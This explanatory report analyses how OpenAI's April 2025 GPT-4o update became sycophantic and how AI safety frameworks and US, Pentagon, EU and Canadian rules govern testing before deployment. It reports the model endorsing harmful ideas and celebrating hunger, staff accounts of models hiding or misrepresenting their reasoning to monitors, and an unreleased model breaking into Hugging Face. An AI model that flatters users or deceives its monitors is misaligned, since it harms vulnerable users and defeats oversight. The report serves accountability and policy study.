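OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each gets.

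The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.64. The flattering answer scores higher once the main signal's weight drops below 60%. If three changes each take eight percentage points off that weight, any two leave it at 64%,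 and the honest answer still scores higher. All three reduce it to 56%, and training begins to favour flattery, a problem that testing each change separately would not reveal.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. People can rate an answer as soon as they have read it, when flattery is pleasant and they don't yet know whether the advice was good.

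### What the tests measured

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner.

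| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' sense of how the model behaves | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

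No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the risk was well known. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing it in connection with GPT-4o for a while. Anthropic, a rival, had built a test for it in 2022.

The A/B test measured users' approval, and training had just rewarded much the same thing. If training had taught the model to flatter people, users would probably like it more, so a good result was no evidence against sycophancy. The Home Office's evidence on the asylum policy search tool had a similar weakness, because the department judged the tool largely by users' opinions.

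Harm to the few users most vulnerable to flattery is also hard to see in an average over all users. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at that time. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and they might well have given the flattering version high ratings.

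### How vague the warning was

OpenAI's account of the testers' warning differs from that of employees. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three of them said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

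Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion was left out of the formal test report. But a complaint about excessive validation is specific enough to test. The team could have written 100 prompts describing bad ideas and counted how many the old and new versions endorsed. If the old version had endorsed 20 and the new one 40, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 such comparisons.

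OpenAI considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and decided that the positive signals from users outweighed them. A reasonable argument for this decision is that experts who try every new version will often dislike something about it. Suppose one update in ten is seriously flawed, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. Only about 23% of the updates that worry them are then flawed, so a company that blocked every update that worried its testers would hold back more than three sound updates for each flawed one.

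This is an argument against blocking an update on a hunch, but not against delaying it for a few days to investigate. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, so waiting another week would have made little difference, and users would still have had a working chatbot. The company later said that the launch was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements missed.

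### Four days in use

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Bloomberg in reporting that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated going hungry. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* also describes the update as endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

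On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI found and removed the fault quickly, which a supporter of early release could cite, but giving the update to fewer people at first would surely have produced the same complaints. OpenAI went from a small trial to all of ChatGPT's users, about 500 million people each week, within two days. If it had given the update to 5% of them over that first weekend, at most about 25 million people would have encountered the fault.

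Monitoring also worked much less well for milder sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, released in late March, was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged the problem in "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had received strange emails that March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The newspaper did not attribute these cases to the version OpenAI withdrew, but they suggest that public complaints are a poor way to detect private harm to people who like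 the product.

### The promise to block releases

In its second account, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised several changes:

- to consider behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B results look good;
- to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- to add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other evaluations;
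- to let volunteers try some versions before launch;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches is the most important because OpenAI had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. The promise left open how strong a tester's objection must be and who decides when testers and product managers disagree. It applied to new launches, so it gave OpenAI no reason to withdraw the March version, which was already in use.

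Later releases offer only indirect evidence that OpenAI has applied the rule. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had improved the behaviour, but we can't tell from this whether it would have held the model back if the behaviour had been worse.

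Commercial pressure also returned quickly. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures that had favoured HH.

There appears to be no public case of OpenAI holding back a release mainly because a model was sycophantic or unreliable. Such a case could have gone unreported, since a company has little reason to announce a version it never launched. The closest public example is from August 2026, when OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended. However, it did so because of a security incident and a model's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks.

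### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

The large AI companies publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. OpenAI published the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, also deals with catastrophic risks.

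| Framework | Harm it is meant to prevent | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No deployment above a "High" capability threshold without sufficient safeguards; above "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance | A material contribution to over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in one incident | No deployment if the remaining risk is too high |
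| Anthropic | Catastrophe through weapons, sabotage by AI systems or very fast automated research | Published risk reports and planned protections |

None of these thresholds fits the GPT-4o update well. The Preparedness Framework tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To add a category, OpenAI requires, among other things, that the harm be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence that builds over months would probably fail that test. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns persuasion risks to the Model Spec and usage rules instead of the framework. The newer framework includes harmful manipulation, but mainly covers influence campaigns, and describes the company's approach to it as exploratory. A fault that harms many people in separate conversations may also never produce a single incident with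 50 deaths.

A company has good reason to keep such a framework narrow, because covering every kind of fault might leave too little attention for the worst ones. Anthropic makes this argument and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. But a government department shouldn't take a supplier's safety framework as evidence that the model summarises interviews accurately.

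OpenAI also treats doubt differently under its framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical level of ability in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened its safeguards before it had proof, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating about three weeks later. By contrast, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because testers had not shown that anything was wrong. A possible cyberweapon justifies far more caution than a flattering chatbot, but OpenAI could have applied a less demanding version of the same rule to GPT-4o by requiring someone to investigate a tester's specific doubt before launch.

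The strict rules have also been changing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

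OpenAI is rewriting its framework after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and new monitoring that uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitors. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Who will apply them is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*).

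### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen sources. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety.

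The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't say what share of employees agree with them. But their view is based on more than a feeling, since they told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they used to be, and the companies have more reason to take an expert's unexplained doubt seriously.

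OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports that claim.

### When a supplier updates an approved tool

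A government department that buys an AI tool usually approves it based on tests of one version. If the supplier then changes the underlying model, the department may be using a system that nobody has tested for its purpose. OpenAI made such a change to GPT-4o in April 2025. It admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

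Suppliers now have some duties to document changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities. But these safety reports deal with severe risks such as cyberattacks, so they might not cover an update that made a model slightly more likely to leave facts out of a summary.

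Sycophancy could affect official decisions. If a caseworker asks a policy search tool whether a region is safe for a returning asylum seeker, a sycophantic model may answer differently depending on whether the caseworker seems to expect a yes or a no. Staff might also like the tool better for this. A department can check for the problem by asking the same question twice, phrased once to suggest a yes and once to suggest a no, and comparing the answers.

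The most useful protection is to run the same test cases on the old and new versions before switching. Suppose a department has 300 cases that the supplier has never seen, and the old version gets 27 of them (9%) wrong. The new version corrects five of those errors but makes 20 new ones, for a total of 42 (14%). If these results came from two separate samples of 300 cases, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Because the cases are the same, the department can look at just the 25 whose result changed. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance only about once in 250 times. The department can also check the 20 new errors for anything they have in common, because reviewers who have learned the old version's mistakes may not notice new ones.

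This works only if the department controls when the change happens. Its contract can require the supplier to give advance notice, keep the version fixed until testing is finished, and let the department return to the earlier version. Staying on an old version indefinitely isn't safe either, because its known faults remain and the supplier may eventually stop supporting it. Whatever approval rules apply, someone in the department has to decide which changes are large enough to need a new approval, and OpenAI's experience suggests that they can't rely on the supplier to judge whether an update is minor.

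Restoring an old model doesn't undo the decisions that staff made with the new one. The invented benefits office decides about 40 claims each working day, so a faulty update that lasted four working days would affect about 160 claimants. To find and recheck those claims, the office would need a record of which version produced each output.

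## United States rules for federal agencies and the Pentagon

Memorandum M-25-21 lists the steps US federal agencies must complete before and after they use AI for consequential decisions. Agencies must plan to reassess an important AI system after any modification large enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. This rule addresses situations like OpenAI's unannounced change to GPT-4o, which left customers to find out for themselves whether they were still using the product they had tested. The memorandum sets no limit on errors, so an agency can complete every step and still deploy a system with an unexplained error pattern. It also doesn't cover weapons or other national security systems, and the Pentagon's own AI strategy treats delay as the greater risk.

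### Which uses are high-impact

Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. His memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to adopt AI faster and requires minimum practices only for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

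The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include deciding who is eligible for benefits, detecting fraud against government services, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers, and screening applicants for federal jobs. Most of the government tools in the earlier cases would fall into one of these categories.

A use can still be high-impact when a human reviews the output, but the term "principal basis" is open to interpretation. A US agency with a tool like the Home Office's interview summaries could argue that its officers decide from the transcript and treat the summary only as an aid. The National Hurricane Center could argue that no single AI model is a principal basis for a forecast that draws on many models. The hurricane center's argument is stronger because its forecasters always see the other models'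 output, whereas an officer short of time may read little except the summary.

To remove a presumed use from the class, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule that finding, and OMB can ask to see it. The agency must publish a summary but does not need outside approval to remove the use.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, used this ambiguity. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) that the office said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. That may be right if recruiters form an independent view of each applicant, but in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory system influenced whom recruiters chose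 even though they made the final choice.

### Seven minimum practices

A high-impact use must meet seven requirements. Several contain qualifications that let an agency decide how much to do.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test the system and plan how to reduce risks, in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Choice of tests and pass mark |
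| Impact assessment | Record benefits, data quality, possible harms, costs and an independent review | Benefits may rest on "qualitative analysis" instead of metrics |
| Monitoring | Test and review the system in use, looking for harm and for changes in the system or its context | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who operate the system | How much training is "sufficient" |
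| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use, and a fail-safe against significant harm | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeal | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment on the system | "Where appropriate" |

An agency that buys a closed commercial product must still test it, even if the agency has no access to the model. It has to either send the system its own questions and examine the answers, or give the supplier test data and get the results.

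The impact assessment requires an agency to compare the expected benefit of AI with its existing process and to consider the effects of both using AI and not using it. This comes closest to the comparison that the earlier cases called for. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias to make that comparison, but a US agency could do less, because the memorandum doesn't require it to measure the existing process's error rate.

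An independent reviewer then looks for gaps in the assessment. The reviewer works for the same agency but must not have helped develop the system. The agency has to show the reviewer's comments to the official who accepts the risk, and that official signs the assessment. The reviewer can't veto the decision.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The older memorandum had separate classes for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes the newer approach as more flexible and driven by the agencies. Much of the content survived, but M-25-21 dropped the requirement that agencies notify people when rights-impacting AI led to a decision against them. It requires an opportunity to appeal, but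 claimants who aren't told that AI was involved may not know to look for an AI error.

### Who decides what is good enough

The memorandum contains many deadlines but no error rate, minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups. It requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but does not define that level.

In practice, the official who signs uses their own judgement to set the suitability threshold. Vought wants agencies to give this power to trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the programme's outcome. A benefits manager knows how a wrong refusal affects a claimant, which a technology office may not, but the manager may also be under pressure to clear a backlog. Similarly, in the British police, an officer whose colleagues wanted more leads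 set the threshold for face searches.

Under the current text, an official can see a system's test score before deciding whether it is good enough. OMB could require each agency to write down its own pass mark before testing, for the whole caseload and for the groups it can identify. An official who later accepted a worse result would have to explain why. A single federal pass mark would be hard to defend, because an error rate that is tolerable in a tool that sorts applications for a second look could be disastrous in one that controls traffic signals.

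The memorandum requires an agency to safely discontinue a high-impact use of AI that doesn't comply with the minimum practices, and to cease using the AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". The agency can check the first requirement against a list, but compliance shows little about accuracy. An agency would have to drop a tool that is right 99% of the time if it never completed an impact assessment, yet could keep a tool that is right 80% of the time with complete paperwork. The second requirement addresses the danger directly, but the agency itself judges whether it has reduced the risk enough. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a system can't rely on it alone in court.

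### The pilot exemption

Pilots don't have to meet the minimum practices. Section 4 sets four conditions for this exemption:

- the pilot is "of limited scale and duration";
- the agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- when possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision;
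- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

None of the conditions bars the AI's output from affecting real cases, so a pilot can also be an operational deployment. The text sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, and does not require the agency to state what it wants to learn or what result would end the pilot. It is also unclear who can opt out. A claimant who talks to a chatbot interacts with AI, but one whose file a model scores in the background arguably doesn't, although the score may matter more.

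The exemption makes sense for a small trial of an unproven tool. Requiring a complete appeals system for a three-week test with 50 volunteers would discourage agencies from testing. The exemption makes less sense when the agency already has a report of unexplained errors, because people in the pilot then face a known risk with fewer protections than people will have after the pilot ends.

If the invented benefits office let its AI system decide 1,000 randomly chosen claims without review, it would make about 50 more wrong decisions than under the existing process. Running the system alongside the existing process would give the office the same information without those extra errors. The memorandum allows both designs and gives no preference to the safer one.

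Outsiders can learn little about a pilot. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to include pilots in their yearly inventories of AI uses, but its questions about testing, independent review and appeals apply only to fully deployed high-impact uses. The policy of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, makes one official responsible for certifying that high-impact pilots may go ahead "without one or more minimum risk management practices".

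### Waivers

A waiver is harder to get than a certificate for a pilot. The chief AI officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, can waive one or more minimum requirements for a specific AI application or component. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

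The officer can't delegate this power, must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and can revoke it at any time. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the agency must report the scope, justification and evidence to OMB. It must also publish a summary. Even if the AI use is too sensitive to disclose, OMB requires the agency to publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

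A waiver could be reasonable in an emergency. If a flood destroyed an agency's records, waiting for a full independent review could leave thousands of people without payments. But the "unacceptable impediment" ground is open to abuse, because an understaffed agency can describe almost any review as an impediment. Some agencies have stricter rules. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

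A waiver excuses an agency from a required practice, such as testing or offering an appeal. The memorandum sets no error limit, so an agency needs a waiver to deploy a system it hasn't tested, but not to deploy one it has tested and found to have an unexplained error pattern.

### What an agency could do with a bad test report

Suppose the invented benefits office is a US agency, and testers report that its AI system gets 9% of claims wrong and that most of the errors fall in a group they can't explain. The chief AI officer and the official who would sign to accept the risk have four lawful choices under M-25-21.

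| Choice | What the agency must do | What it means for claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Block or delay | Nothing further; nobody signs | The existing process continues, with a 4% error rate |
| Pilot | Limit scale and duration, obtain the chief AI officer's certificate, offer a way out when possible | The AI may decide some real claims without all seven practices |
| Waive | Justify in writing why a particular practice would do more harm than good, then report and publish it | The AI may decide claims without that practice |
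| Deploy | Complete the seven practices; an official accepts the remaining risk | The AI decides claims, with the known errors on file |

The memorandum gives a general instruction to accelerate, but it doesn't force the office to deploy or set a deadline for any particular tool, so an official can refuse to sign for a system with a known fault. The pressure to sign is political. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules for slow adoption of AI in agencies. An official who delays a tool for six months to look for the cause of its errors may have to show that the delay isn't the kind of bureaucracy Barbaccia meant.

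To deploy the system, the office would have to list the errors in the impact assessment and describe any measures it planned to address them. Opponents could argue that the duty to cease applies because nobody can properly reduce a risk whose cause is unknown. The office could reply that caseworkers review each output and that claimants can appeal. The memorandum does not resolve this dispute or specify how many errors the reviewers must catch. If they caught 60%, the office could have a complete, signed assessment and still give 24% of the affected group a wrong decision.

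Other laws could stop it. If the group's members were mostly of one race, the pattern might break anti-discrimination law regardless of what the official had signed. That law would not protect people who had only a branch office with a poor scanner in common.

An agency can also avoid these choices by finding that the use is not high-impact, in which case the seven practices do not apply. The office could hardly justify that finding for a system that decides claims, but it would have a better argument for a tool that only summarises or ranks them.

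### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses of AI or stop those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and published its findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, filled in the compliance questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to development or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. In these cases the deadline seems to have worked as Vought intended.

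Other agencies also had gaps in their safeguards or reporting. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventories and did not respond. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. It uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by matching their photographs against a database. Without an updated inventory, the public can't tell whether the department has completed the testing and review that M-25-21 requires for the app.

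The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department changed a total of three uses from high-impact to not high-impact. Two were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory. The change may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But a reclassified tool stays in use without the minimum practices, while the four tools that Veterans Affairs withdrew are no longer in use. A count of non-compliant uses alone would not distinguish reclassification from withdrawal, because both reduce it.

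Reporters found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need a waiver. The low number could mean that most agencies comply, or that they have easier options. Calling a use a pilot or reclassifying it requires less evidence and publicity than a waiver does. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expects waivers to become more common and thinks they could show how well agencies are managing the risks.

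A more serious limitation of the inventories is that they do not show whether a system passed its tests. For each deployed high-impact use, OMB asks agencies nine questions, most of them multiple choice, including whether they have tested the system, trained its operators and set up an appeal process. It does not ask for an error rate, a gap between groups or a list of unresolved faults.

Later audits found that some agencies had trouble with the first step, knowing what AI they have. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in the inventory it published before the deadline. In September, its inspector general said the agency needed to classify high-impact uses better and needed an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had required large agencies to set up such boards by July 2025. At the Agriculture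 Department, where Will reported an official's view that the department could no longer afford human review, auditors found that managers had prioritized AI implementation over security controls. MeriTalk, another news site on government technology, reports that the department did not fully meet the governance requirements for its critical AI systems.

### The tax agency

The most detailed public evidence concerns the IRS. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. Many look for tax fraud or errors. Typically, a model scores a return or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to go ahead. Like Amsterdam's applicants, a taxpayer whom the model wrongly flags may be investigated even if the final decision is right.

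The IRS cut its AI governance team by more than three-quarters in early 2025, while the number of AI uses was growing. That March, it suspended its central reviews of AI uses, citing changes in federal guidance, and left oversight to the units that used the tools. It resumed independent review of high-impact uses in February 2026, two months before the deadline.

GAO found at least one fault in 62 inventory entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, so it is impossible to tell whether the benefit justifies the errors. The inventory also left out tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. Officials who managed a contract with ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, told GAO they had not known that its service used AI, so they could hardly have tested the AI for error patterns.

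The IRS built one tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now use it to choose which taxpayers to audit for suspected errors. The IRS recorded all three uses as a single use because they have a similar goal. GAO objected that each use could have its own risks. The calculation for Amsterdam supports GAO's objection, because a threshold that works for one group of taxpayers can produce far more false positives in a group where fewer people have made errors.

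Staff cuts may also make the models worse. IRS officials told GAO that fewer auditors will conduct fewer audits, leaving less information about which returns contained errors. The agency needs that information to retrain its models and to check whether the current ones are wrong, so the models' errors may grow as the IRS becomes less able to detect them.

GAO examined the inventory as it stood in June 2025, so its findings describe how the IRS prepared for the deadline, not whether it complied afterwards. A September 2026 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, covers compliance. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that of the five AI uses the inspectors examined, one had documents describing how staff had tested the data and the other four had no testing documentation.

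Staff said they had checked the data, and they may have. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the agency. But without written records, an independent reviewer can't assess the tests, and an official can't make an informed decision to accept the errors. IRS managers admitted that they had not made documentation a priority.

The IRS also told the inspectors that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026. M-25-21 required these assessments before deployment and gave agencies until April 2026 to fix existing uses. Unless the IRS had waivers, which FedScoop does not mention, it should have stopped using those systems in April. Stopping a fraud model during tax season would have caused problems, but a waiver for critical operations exists for that situation. If the IRS continued without one, it avoided having to explain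 its reasons publicly. OMB can ask agencies for proof of compliance, but M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

### National security systems

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems to include those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of military forces, but not routine business software such as payroll. The memorandum therefore covers a Pentagon tool that screens job applicants but not one that selects targets. The Pentagon also does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses.

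An agency could be tempted to use the label to avoid the rules. OMB (2024) warned that applying the label is "not a determination for an agency to make lightly", because the law limits the grounds for it and adds strict security requirements.

### The Pentagon's argument from speed

Pete Hegseth, head of the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026. It describes military AI as a race that the fastest side will win, and argues that the department must accept imperfect alignment (AI that does not behave exactly as its users intend) because moving too slowly is riskier. It lists slow testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, and allows waivers of requirements that are not in statute. It also aims to give the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of public release.

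The argument for early use of AI hurricane forecasts applies more strongly to military systems. Some soldiers may die because a system that would have helped them detect an incoming missile was still in testing. An opponent may also field its own imperfect systems without waiting. Armed forces learn from use, so a side that starts a year later may remain behind even after it has the same technology.

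The harm from a delay depends on its length and on the chance that the system will be needed in the meantime. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year of a war in which a particular weapon would matter. A three-month test then has about a 1% chance of making the weapon unavailable when it is needed. That may still be too high if the weapon could decide the outcome, and supporters of faster approval can add that a visible advantage helps to prevent wars. But the risk has to be calculated for each system, not assumed from a general rule that slowness is worse.

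The strategy also covers very different tools. An officer can rewrite a poor draft from an office chatbot, but nobody can correct a missile strike afterwards. A 30-day target may therefore be reasonable for the chatbot, and a department with a stock of test questions could check a new model within that time.

War also makes an unexplained error pattern more dangerous, because an opponent will look for it. Suppose a drone defence system recognises 99% of drones in ordinary tests and misses only those with a certain paint pattern. If the enemy discovers the pattern and repaints its whole fleet, the system may miss nearly all of it. A storm can't adapt to defeat a forecast, so the hurricane center could safely rely on past error rates in a way that an army can't.

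### Testing rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's own rules for this risk include Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which Vought names among the policies that govern national security systems. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts, and show that it works as expected. They must also minimise the chance and consequences of failures that could lead it to attack the wrong target. If the system later changes, for example by learning from new data, it must be tested again.

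Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

These testing requirements are stricter than M-25-21's, which do not mention an adversary who adapts. But the directive has no numerical error limit either, so the senior reviewers decide what is safe enough. Because it is department policy rather than statute, the department's leaders can change it. The directive already has an emergency route, so urgent cases don't require weaker testing for all the others.

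In February 2026, Anthropic, a supplier, refused the department's demand to allow any lawful use of its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a company should not decide which lawful uses the armed forces could make of its product. It then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how to fight, but its authority does not make a model more reliable, and the supplier may know the model's faults best.

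Critics also doubt that the department can still test as its directive requires. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational testing office by about half, to 46 people, to save money and reduce duplication. The armed services do much of the testing themselves, so the cut did not halve the number of tests, but it left fewer people who can check those tests without belonging to the service that wants the weapon. The department would probably need more such people than before to field new models every few months and still test them realistically.

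## European and Canadian rules for fitness before use

The EU's AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making both set conditions that a public body must meet before it uses AI to help decide people's cases. Like the American memorandum M-25-21, neither sets an error limit. The AI Act requires a system's developer to choose thresholds before testing and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Canadian directive ranks systems by how much harm their decisions could do, and requires more senior approval for those that could do the most. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so for now only the Canadian rules are in force.

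### Which public uses are high-risk in the EU

The AI Act covers companies and public bodies, but its main conditions apply only to "high-risk" systems. *European Union* (Marchetti, 2026) lists the public uses in this class, which include essential public services, education, staff evaluation, justice, border control and policing. The Act names systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and systems that help officials examine asylum applications.

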